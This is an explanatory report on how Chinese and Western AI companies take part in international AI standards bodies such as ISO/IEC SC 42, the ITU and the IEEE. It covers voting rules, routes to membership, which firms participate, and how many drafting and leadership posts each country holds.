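# Chinese and Western AI companies in international standards committees

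## How does a standards committee work, and how does a company get a seat?

Engineers from competing Chinese and Western AI companies sit on the same international committees, where they write technical standards for AI. A technical standard is a document that sets out terms, test methods or requirements, so that people in different companies and countries can use the same ones. An AI standard may define "training data", specify how to measure a classifier's accuracy, or list what a company has to do before it can claim to manage the risks of its AI systems.

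Most of the joint work happens in three places. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, writes standards in study groups. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers based in the United States, writes them in working groups.

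International standards are voluntary, and none of these organisations can inspect or fine a company that ignores one. A standard gains force when somebody with power over the company, most obviously a legislature, adopts it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the European standards designated for the purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the two organisations' joint rule book, let national members republish any ISO or IEC text as a national standard, and some countries make some national standards compulsory. China is one of them, according to Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations.

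Buyers can do much the same without a law by requiring a standard in a tender. Certification adds to the pressure because a customer can ask for a certificate without reading the standard. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee followed ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors.

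Trade law also gives companies a reason to care about the wording of a standard that binds nobody today, because a government that regulates AI later may have to explain why it departed from the standard. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. The agreement doesn't list approved standards bodies. Instead, a WTO committee has drawn up six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", meaning attention to poorer countries. ISO and IEC place these principles at the start of their Directives.

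### Three routes to a seat

A company cannot join ISO or IEC. Their members are national bodies, one for each country in each organisation, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. An engineer who wants to work on an SC 42 text therefore starts in the mirror committee, the national committee that prepares the country's position. INCITS, an industry standards group that ANSI accredits, runs the American mirror committee. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to China's industry ministry, runs the secretariat of the Chinese one. The national body then appoints the engineer as an expert in one of SC 42's working groups, which draft the texts.

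Under the ISO/IEC Directives, experts in a working group "act in a personal capacity" and do not officially represent their country. The same passage recommends that they keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them. An expert's independence in practice depends on their employer and their national body, and the international rules barely regulate either. The rules link experts to the body that appointed them, regardless of employer, so a company with staff in several countries can have employees appointed by more than one national body in the same group.

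Each country has one vote, and at committee meetings only the head of its delegation or a stand-in may cast it. Even a company with ten experts in a working group has no vote on the finished draft. It can only try to influence its country's vote through the mirror committee, the national group that decides the country's position. Delegations include experts from companies and other organizations. When JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, China sent 29 experts from industry, universities and research institutions, led by a vice president of CESI, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

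Each national body chooses whether to join a committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment. A P-member that misses a required ballot, or that skips two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the work, gets a reminder and can then be moved to observer status for at least a year.

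A company can also reach a working group through an association it belongs to, without going through a national body. Non-profit associations can become liaison organisations, and those with the fullest status, category A, may appoint experts and propose new work, but cannot vote. ISO lists the ITU, the IEEE, the WTO and MLCommons, an industry association known for its AI benchmarks, among SC 42's category A liaisons. A working group's chair can also invite a single specialist as a guest for up to two meetings.

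The ITU works differently because its members are states. China's industry ministry represents China there, as Clingendael notes, and the State Department leads for the United States. Companies join one branch of the organisation as sector members. They pay an annual fee and normally need their own government's approval to join. A company takes part under its own name, which it cannot do in ISO/IEC. It can submit contributions, the documents a study group works on, and its employees can serve as rapporteurs, who lead the work on one topic, called a Question. Study groups settle most technical texts by consensus, but member states decide on texts with regulatory or policy implications.

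The IEEE has no national members, so a company can join a working group without being appointed by a national body such as SAC in China or ANSI in the United States. Each working group is made up of either individuals or organisations. In an individual working group every engineer has a vote, so a company that sends eight active engineers may have eight votes, although all of them must declare their affiliation. In an entity working group each company, university or agency has one vote, however many people it sends. A wider ballot follows, in which at least 75 per cent of the voters must respond and 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no must approve.

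A company with good relations at home can use the ISO/IEC or ITU route, while one that wants to act without its national body will find the IEEE easier. The organisations follow each other's work. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), which records the committee's April meeting in Seoul, includes a formal statement to the ITU's standards arm on guidance for generative AI applications.

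### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42005 is an example of how SC 42 develops a standard. It gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a ballot in April 2022, according to JTC 1's meeting history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and published the standard in May 2025. ChatGPT was released during that period, two and a half years before publication.

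The stages below follow the Directives that came into force on 5 October 2026. 42005 went through the same sequence, though some details have changed since.

| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least five P-members that voted yes | 12-week ballot, or 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No separate limit |
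| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among P-members, in the chair's judgement | 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | International standard | Correction of errors | 6 weeks |

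A company cannot make the proposal itself and has to persuade a national body, a category A liaison or another authorised proposer to do so. The proposer names a project leader and should provide a first draft, or at least an outline. This favours whoever has prepared the text, since everybody else spends the next two years amending it. A national body that votes no must give its reasons, or the vote does not count.

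Even the country that runs the secretariat cannot stop a proposal alone. At the Seoul meeting, the United States objected to a second ballot on a proposed document about lightweight AI systems, which need little computing power. The ballot went ahead, and by September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed the document as a project of one of its working groups.

During the working draft, the project editor usually has the most influence over the wording. This is the expert who holds the draft and works the comments into it. SC 42's records use "project editor" for the person in charge of a project. The new Directives instead name a project leader, who manages the project from start to finish, and let the committee appoint a separate project editor. If there is no editor, the leader does both jobs. Whoever edits the draft must set aside their national position and follow the instructions of the group,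 which can change their wording.

The convenor chairs the working group and reports its recommendations to SC 42. Convenors serve terms of up to three years, and the committee can reappoint them any number of times. They too must act in an international capacity rather than represent their country. A convenor cannot expand a document's scope alone, because that requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting.

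National bodies join the process at the committee draft stage by sending comments, and the committee must respond to each one. The chair of SC 42 then decides whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle it. Two P-members that object to the secretariat's plan for the draft can force a discussion at a meeting.

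Much therefore depends on the chair's judgement, even though the chair has no vote and may not serve as a national delegate in the same committee. ISO (2026) explained in a circular to its members that new rules add to this power by letting the chair skip the committee draft without a decision of the whole committee. The Directives still call for consultation with the working group first.

The enquiry ballot is open to every national body, including those that have never taken part in SC 42. If 40 P-members and ten other national bodies vote yes or no, the draft needs at least 27 yes votes from P-members and fails if 13 or more of the 50 bodies vote no. China and the United States have one vote each, as does each of the EU's 27 member states. The EU states could block a text by voting together, though Clingendael describes their votes as often divided.

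A no vote in this ballot counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a government that dislikes a text for political reasons has to give a technical objection, even if it is a pretext. A national body also may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs them, a final draft goes out for one more vote, after which only obvious errors can be corrected. A draft that fails can be revised, published as a lesser type of document, or dropped.

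ISO's earlier rules let committees choose an 18-, 24- or 36-month track for each project. In Seoul, SC 42 moved four projects to the 36-month track and one to the 24-month track. The new rules replace the tracks with a single limit of 36 months. A project that has not reached the approval stage by then faces automatic cancellation, and only international standards and their amendments can get one extension of up to 12 months.

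SC 42's record suggests that the short tracks were optimistic for its bigger projects. ISO/IEC 42005 took 37 months from the decision to hold a ballot, and ISO/IEC 42006 took about 33. ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explaining the behaviour of machine-learning models, took almost five years, and would have been cancelled under the limit now in force. SC 42 agreed to the ballot in October 2020, still had only a committee draft in April 2024, and published the document in September 2025.

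### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 publishes international standards and other types of documents, and the differences matter when someone counts documents to measure influence. An international standard goes through the full sequence above. It may contain requirements, as ISO/IEC 42006 does, or only guidance, as ISO/IEC 42005 does.

A technical specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or one on which the committee could not agree on a full standard. It may also contain requirements. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in a single eight-week ballot, without an enquiry among all national bodies. Specifications with competing technical solutions can coexist, provided none conflicts with an international standard. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, is a TS.

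A technical report (TR) provides information, such as survey results, a description of the state of the art, or the reasoning behind a standard. Its editor shapes how people describe a subject, but companies have nothing to comply with because the report can't contain requirements or recommendations. A simple majority of the P-members voting is enough to approve it.

### SC 42

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. The subcommittee first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, where delegates added societal concerns to its programme and agreed to take over JTC 1's work on big data. ANSI has run the secretariat from the beginning, handling drafts, comments and ballots. The Directives require it to set aside any national position in this work.

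The secretariat also nominates the chair, whom JTC 1 must approve by a two-thirds majority. Nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years. According to ISO, Diab's term runs until the end of 2027. SC 42 should have a new chair after that, whom ANSI will nominate. The new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries.

Five working groups do the core drafting in SC 42. Working group 1 handles foundations such as terminology and management systems. Working group 2 handles data, and working group 3 handles trustworthiness, which includes bias, robustness and human oversight. Working group 4 collects use cases and applications. Working group 5, which has a Chinese convenor, covers computational methods. SC 42 also runs six joint groups with other committees, on software testing, health, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment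 and finance.

The subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards. According to its 2025 business plan, the subcommittee had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 publications, 61 more projects under way and more than 800 individual experts. About 250 people attend a plenary, half of them online. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that the April 2026 plenary in Singapore drew more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including China and the United States. Since 75 countries are members, this suggests that quite a few rarely attend.

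Most of a meeting week goes to drafting. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's timetable for October 2024 opens and closes with a plenary, with working group sessions in between. Several of those sessions are on amendments to two standards, one on AI terminology and the other on a framework for machine-learning systems. The committee makes formal decisions in the plenary, usually without dispute. Of the 34 resolutions that SC 42 passed in Seoul, 33 record no objection. Disagreements come out earlier, in the comments on drafts, and SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login.

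## Which Chinese and Western AI companies take part, and which stay away?

The clearest Chinese participants are Huawei and Alibaba, and the clearest Western ones are Microsoft and Google. IBM, Intel and Amazon are also members of the American mirror committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, younger companies that mostly build AI models, don't appear in the public records of the formal committees, but those records have big gaps. SC 42 publishes the names and countries of its officers and editors but not their employers, so company names have to come from national committees, other organisations' member lists and people who attended the meetings.

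### The Chinese companies

On 8 April 2026 CESI held a symposium in Beijing on international AI standards for more than 30 senior standards staff and experts. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) names nine companies that attended: Huawei and ZTE (telecoms equipment), Xiaomi and Hisense (phones and televisions), Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud) and its payments affiliate Ant Group, iFlytek (speech recognition), SenseTime (computer vision) and Sangfor (network security). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also took part, and the industry ministry, commerce ministry and market regulator sent officials.

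CESI presented the national strategy, and others then each reported on one organisation. Huawei covered SC 42 and CAICT covered the ITU. Alibaba covered the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, and its work on AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). This suggests that Chinese companies share what they learn with each other, with government officials present, so a company with nobody in SC 42 can hear from Huawei what is happening there.

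The reason for the meeting was commercial. SESEC says Chinese AI companies that expand abroad find gaps between their practice and international standards, struggle to adapt to foreign rules, and coordinate poorly between the people who deploy AI and those who write standards for it. SESEC gives no examples, so it's unclear which products or countries were involved. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets, complying with the rules there, and mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's technical assessments.

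Other documents connect particular companies to SC 42's drafts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) reappointed Xiaoqi Cao, listed under China, as editor of ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. The roster of IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* includes a Xiaoqi Cao from Huawei. The two seem likely to be the same person, which would make a Huawei engineer the draft's editor. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explicitly identifies Alibaba Cloud staff as contributors to ISO/IEC TS 25568, a draft on the risks of generative AI.

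The evidence that Tencent, SenseTime and iFlytek take part is older. All three belonged to the Chinese delegation at SC 42's first meeting in April 2018, according to *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), an analysis for the American think tank New America. Among the big companies, the evidence for Baidu is the weakest. Baidu and ByteDance contributed to a white paper on AI standards that the delegation presented, but they did this work in China.

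Much the same companies sit on China's domestic committees year after year. EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* listed Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Alibaba Cloud among the 48 members of China's AI standards subcommittee in 2020. Membership has since grown far beyond participation in international work. In July 2025 the subcommittee had 602 member companies but only 106 people on SC 42's register of experts, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Even if every expert worked for a different company, more than four in five member companies would have no one on the register.

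Chinese companies can also take part in standards work through the ITU. ITU official Bilel Jamoussi said that 69 Chinese organisations contribute to its standards, China Daily reported in July 2025. That figure covers all ITU standards work, most of which has little to do with AI.

It is harder to say whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu take part. These start-ups develop some of China's best-known models, including Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. SESEC doesn't name any of them at the April symposium, and none is on the IEEE roster. In late 2024 the industry ministry set up another domestic committee for AI standards, with 41 members. Feng, in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*, reported seats for executives of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and for experts from SenseTime, iFlytek, Ant Group and the chip designer Moore Threads, but didn't mention the three start-ups.

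These absences are weak evidence because most of the 602 member companies are anonymous, and the ministry chose its committee shortly before DeepSeek became famous abroad. No public record shows the three start-ups taking part in the international work, but they could be.

Some Chinese model developers take part in international standards committees. Alibaba develops Qwen, a leading family of models that anyone can download. Ant Group, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent had all released their own models by April 2024, according to TechNode's *Ant, Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024). These companies differ from DeepSeek mainly in being larger and older. They sell many products, and some of them had people working on standards years before ChatGPT was released.

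### The Western companies

The best evidence on American companies comes from INCITS, which runs the US mirror committee. The participant list on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page is undated but was online by April 2024. It includes Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Adobe, Cisco and Oracle. It also includes the State Department, the National Security Agency and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. A later page, INCITS's *AI*, names the committee's officers.

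| Company | Documented role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Employs the US mirror committee's international representative, John Calhoon | INCITS |
| Google | Employs the committee's vice chair, Lenora Zimmerman, whom SC 42 chose in 2024, subject to final approval, as its liaison to a body for film and television engineers | INCITS; ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
| Intel | Member of the committee, and employer of its chair, Rohit Israni, at an earlier date | INCITS |
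| IBM | Member of the committee; its Chinese unit contributed to China's 2018 white paper | INCITS; Ding and colleagues |
| Amazon | Member of the committee through its cloud business | INCITS |
| Siemens | Took part in drafting two Chinese national standards for large AI models | SESEC |

Some roles in the table carry much more responsibility than others. Microsoft and Google have people in posts with responsibility for the American position. IBM and Amazon are members, which may involve little work, since INCITS tells prospective members they can do anything from monitoring the work to contributing text. All members may attend SC 42's international meetings, but there is no public information on how often IBM or Amazon engineers go or what they write when they do.

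Siemens takes part in the Chinese committee. SESEC found that it was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of GB/T 45288, China's national standard for large models, which cover general requirements and testing. Earlier, the Chinese units of IBM, Intel and Panasonic were among the 30 or so contributors to the 2018 white paper. Siemens may well have experts in SC 42 through Germany or another country, but only its Chinese drafting work is on public record.

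American companies are less visible in the IEEE. The AI standards committee's roster, which is also undated, lists three people from Alibaba, two from Huawei, two from Lenovo and one from NVIDIA. No member lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Intel or Amazon as an employer. Several members list no employer or only themselves, so a few of those companies' engineers could be taking part privately.

### Employer and nationality

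A list of countries can be misleading. SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post, according to Ding and colleagues. People familiar with the process told the three analysts that countries fought hard over who would run the secretariat, which ANSI won. The analysts describe the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Diab as chair, as a consolation for China.

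ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) attributes the same post to the United States, which it says "serves as the chair". Both descriptions are defensible, because Diab is an American who was employed by a Chinese company in 2018. We can't tell from Diab's nationality or employer whose interests, if anyone's, Diab favoured. The rules forbid a chair from favouring either side, and the analysts who call the post a consolation prize are interpreting a bargain they didn't witness.

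People can also change employers and keep their committee posts. Israni chaired the American mirror committee while at Intel and now chairs it as head of CertientAI. A table that listed this post under Intel would now be out of date.

The American mirror committee has foreign-owned members. The INCITS list includes the US arms of Nokia, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. Through Futurewei, Huawei had a seat in the American mirror committee as well as the Chinese one, years after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. It is unclear whether Futurewei is still a member.

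This fits what insiders told two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). The study used semi-structured interviews with 50 AI standards experts about the existing standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and who should fill the gaps. Its test case was standards meant to make large language models fairer.

The researchers interviewed people who write standards, people who work for rival bodies such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in government or business. They wanted a range of views because people who write standards have an interest in defending their own institution. They had little choice but to rely on interviews, because for many standards there is no public record of who proposed the text or helped draft it.

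Some interviewees said that large technology companies use their offices around the world to place experts on several national committees. A company whose staff help decide four countries' positions may influence four votes. Roberts and Ziosi don't name the companies or say how many interviewees described the practice, so the interviews are good evidence that it happens but not of how widespread it is.

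Time and money also affect who takes part. One interviewee said large companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Interviewees said charities, smaller companies and poorer countries are underrepresented. On this account, Huawei and Microsoft have more in common with each other as participants than either has with a small company from its own country.

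### What they want from the work

The most obvious motive for Chinese companies is market access, the subject of the April symposium. CESI shares this motive, and its plans for 2026 include closer ties with ANSI, the European standards bodies and the ITU, partly to create "more global exposure and opportunities for Chinese products", according to SESEC's summary.

Alibaba Cloud staff contribute to the ISO/IEC international draft on generative AI risks. They were also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese national standard on the same subject, and took its structure from the international draft. An Alibaba Cloud expert told the Chinese committee that the international draft's detailed provisions probably wouldn't suit China, and that the changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count as an adoption of the ISO/IEC document, even a modified one.

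Most of the Chinese experts liked the proposal anyway, and many wanted to publish it before the international text was finished. They hoped to set early rules for the industry and gain a first-mover advantage. Alibaba can thus use the same work to influence two documents. It learns early what foreign customers may ask for and has a say in what Chinese regulators may expect. The arrangement also lets a Chinese company help write an international text without expecting China to use it as written.

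The Chinese government has its own reasons for taking part in international standards work, which the companies don't necessarily share. Ding and colleagues trace some of these reasons to the early internet, whose rules others wrote before China had much say. Officials speak of winning a "right to speak" in international bodies, and Chinese media praised CESI for gaining a convenor's post at SC 42's first meeting. According to a Chinese saying, first-tier companies make standards, second-tier ones make technology and third-tier ones make products. The industry ministry's 2024 guidelines set a target for China to take part in at least 20 international standards by 2026. A company that supplies an expert helps to meet this target, which may improve its standing with the ministry.

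Their list of motives also includes patents, because companies whose patented inventions are part of a mobile phone standard collect royalties from everyone whose products use it. This reasoning applies poorly to most of SC 42's output. A company can follow a guide to managing AI risks without licensing anyone's invention, so royalties are unlikely to explain why Huawei or Alibaba sends people to write one.

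Western companies have left less evidence of their motives. One motive is to get information early. While still at Intel, Israni pitched membership by saying that new members could see which standards were under development and work out what these meant for their organisation. Another likely motive is to influence regulation, since the EU's AI Act relies heavily on standards.

Siemens's work in China probably has a similar explanation, although the company hasn't given one publicly. The GB/T 45288 series supports China's rules on generative AI, so a company that sells AI in China has good reason to want a say in how testers will measure it, and it is easier to object to a requirement while it is still a draft. Voluntary Chinese standards can also become hard to avoid. CESI has announced trial assessments under another standard, GB/T 46347, which grades how well an organisation manages AI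 risks. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private customers in China to ask European suppliers for such assessments.

Prestige comes up often in Chinese accounts of standards work and hardly at all in Western ones, perhaps because of who wrote them. Chinese officials publicise the posts their experts win, whereas Microsoft has little to gain from telling its customers who represents it at INCITS.

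### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are missing

Large companies took part, but interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards-making. The interviewees said this was because these companies have no tradition of taking part and little time or incentive to learn the procedures.

The second reason is that most international AI standards deal with harm to other people, such as unfair decisions or unsafe systems, rather than with making products work together. Computer makers need to agree on internet protocols whether or not a government asks them to, because computers that follow different protocols can't exchange data. But ChatGPT works just as well technically if OpenAI ignores ISO/IEC's guidance on bias. Without pressure from a regulator or a customer, a company does the work of writing such a standard and sees little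 of the benefit. Interviewees said that the developers preferred quicker organisations, which publish documents that serve much the same purpose.

This explanation comes from people outside OpenAI who work on standards, and OpenAI might describe its choice differently. It also doesn't explain why Google and Microsoft, which face the same weak incentives, take part. Habit probably accounts for much of the difference, since both have spent decades selling software to governments and large companies, and those customers ask about standards.

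No public committee document since the interviews shows an expert from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in SC 42. Google is represented by its standards staff, but it is unclear whether anyone from DeepMind also takes part. The INCITS participant list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, but it also omits Google, where the committee's vice chair works, so it is either too old or too incomplete to be strong evidence that the other two are absent.

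The developers have moved closer to formal standards by other routes. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* invited people to join a new INCITS project on the risks of the most advanced AI systems, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The head of the Frontier Model Forum endorsed the project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the forum, so this is probably the closest the model developers have come to the committees where Chinese companies sit. But the project is American, and Chinese experts would normally see the text only if ANSI or another authorised proposer took it to SC 42. ANSI's invitation doesn't list the companies that have joined.

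OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes tests of the company's models with the US and British governments' AI institutes as a foundation for practices that others could standardise. Anthropic has instead gone to OASIS, an industry consortium that develops standards and open-source software. Anthropic employee Jason Clinton won a seat on its board, according to OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025). Microsoft already had someone on the board.

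A company can also influence an ISO/IEC text without sending anyone to the committee. MLCommons, the benchmark association with liaison status at SC 42, took part in the subcommittee's plenary in Sydney. It reports that two standards on testing AI systems now refer to its benchmarks. Engineers who help build a benchmark can therefore affect how people apply an international standard, even if they have never dealt with a national body.

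### Where model developers and Chinese companies do meet

OpenAI has, at least nominally, worked on a standard with Chinese companies. In April 2024 TechNode reported, based on an announcement from Ant Group, that OpenAI and Meta had joined Ant Group, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to produce two documents, one on testing the security of large language models and the other on training people to work with generative AI. TechNode described the documents both as United Nations publications and as the work of a non-profit organisation. The difference matters because the UN agency for such standards is the ITU, which did not produce these documents.

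A similar group formed that September. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* listed the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu and the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta as working on security standards for language models within the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva. Neither report explains who wrote what, so a company's contribution may have ranged from an afternoon of review to months of an engineer's time.

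The Agentic AI Foundation is a more substantial meeting place. OpenAI (2025) announced in December 2025 that it was founding the organisation with Anthropic and the payments company Block, as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the early backers. Anthropic gave the foundation its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Block gave goose, an open-source agent.

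Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation within three months of its launch. The foundation announced them as Gold Members in February, along with 16 other companies (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Amazon's David Nalley became chair of the board at the same time. Alibaba joined in August, when membership reached 247 organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation also planned a conference in China for September.

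The companies' stated reasons are partly promotional. Alibaba's technology chief spoke of making AI affordable and accessible to everyone. Lenovo was more specific, saying it wants agents that can move between personal devices, company systems and the cloud. It sells products for all three. Huawei cited its use of agents across its own cloud and consumer products. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent the market from splitting into incompatible systems.

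These motives support the explanation that Roberts and Ziosi heard for OpenAI's absence from SC 42. MCP is a connecting standard, and companies could adopt it without waiting for a regulator. Without a common protocol, developers would have to build a separate link between each model and each database or calendar, so OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from having one even though they compete. Huawei and Alibaba gain too, because tools that others build for MCP can then work with their models.

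Companies join the foundation without going through a national body. Its protocols were in use before it existed. By OpenAI's count, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent tools had adopted AGENTS.md when the company donated the format.

Chinese companies start from a weaker position in the foundation than in SC 42, where China is formally the equal of the United States. Three American companies supplied the foundation's founding projects, and Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba joined later. The membership announcements don't show how many of their engineers contribute code or influence decisions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu don't appear in the announcements.

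The IETF lies somewhere in between. Engineers take part as individuals rather than in national delegations, but the organisation has decades of practice in agreeing on a text. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO once tried to write internet standards but had little success because newer organisations such as the IETF had more support. Work on protocols for agents could also move to newer organisations. Alibaba follows the IETF's work on these protocols closely enough to brief its competitors, though SESEC doesn't say which Western engineers Alibaba meets there. Standards on bias or risk management are less likely to move, because companies have less reason to cooperate on them without outside pressure.

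## How much of the work do Chinese delegates lead, and what influence does it give them?

Chinese experts lead a modest share of the work in SC 42 and a far larger share in the ITU. By December 2025 they had led six of SC 42's roughly 40 published documents (15 per cent) and were leading five of the about 61 in progress (8 per cent). In the ITU's study groups, Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored more than half of all contributions in 2021. That figure covers everything the ITU standardises, including mobile networks and cables, so it is a poor guide to their share of the AI work.

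### Documents and posts in SC 42

CESI presented the counts of six and five to China's mirror committee, and SESEC published them with a list of titles. The totals come from the business plan that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 circulated in September 2025. The percentages are approximate because SC 42 may have published a few more documents in the three months between CESI's counts and the business plan's totals.

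CESI calls all six published documents international standards, but only two have that status. One sets out a process for managing the quality of machine learning data (ISO/IEC 5259-4). The other is a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, the building of systems around structured facts and rules (ISO/IEC 5392). Two more are technical specifications, on controllability and on measuring classifier performance, and the last two are technical reports. The five documents in progress should have higher status overall. Going by their reference numbers, three should become full standards and two should become technical specifications.

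CESI may also have undercounted. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) credits Chinese experts with leading ISO/IEC 20546, a 2019 overview and vocabulary of big data, and a five-part series on big data architecture. Exovera, a technology company owned by an American defence contractor, wrote the study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after Congress told NIST to commission one. SC 42 inherited the overview and apparently four parts of the series from an older group. If Chinese experts led all of these, and all are among the 40, the Chinese share rises from 15 per cent to more than a quarter. CESI left them off its 2025 list, perhaps because the work began before SC 42 existed. Outsiders can't easily check who led them, because ISO doesn't name the editors of its finished standards.

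Fifteen per cent is close to China's share of the experts on SC 42's register, which was about 13 per cent (106 people) in July 2025. China's mirror committee recruited 23 experts for the register during 2024, according to SESEC. If the 49 participating countries split the work evenly, each would do about 2 per cent, so China does several times as much as the average member.

China has a smaller share of the leading posts. The business plan lists 19, including the chair, the committee manager and the convenors of the working groups. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. China, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia hold one each, and China's is the convenorship of working group 5. Ireland's four posts show that this measure is a poor guide to the size of a country's AI industry.

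CESI told the mirror committee that Chinese experts convene both working group 2, on data, and working group 5. But the business plan names an American, David Boyd, as convenor of working group 2, and SC 42's records of both its 2024 plenaries also name him. According to Exovera, the convenor in 2022 was Wo Chang of NIST. So Americans held the post until at least September 2025.

CESI could still be right about December if a Chinese expert took over that autumn. In October 2024 SC 42 appointed convenors for working groups 1, 3 and 4 for 2025 to 2027, but not for groups 2 and 5, so the terms of those two convenors must end on other dates. No public SC 42 document shows a handover, so the safer count is one convenor. CESI also claims that China has the secretary of working group 5, a post the business plan leaves out. If both claims are right, China would have three posts out of 20.

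### Who edits the drafts

Counting project editors comes closer to showing who does the writing. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 list editors by country. In October 2024 the committee re-appointed editors for 27 projects. At that meeting and the one in April, it also backed 20 nominations for editors of new or preliminary projects.

| Country | Editors re-appointed, October 2024 | New nominations, April and October 2024 |
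|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 |
| India | 2 | 5 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

China and the United States have the same numbers as each other in both columns. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each had twice as many existing projects as either country, while India and South Korea were quicker to start new ones. India's five nominations cover only three projects, because two of the projects came up at both meetings. The re-appointments don't cover every SC 42 project, so the table is better evidence of the pattern than of exact shares.

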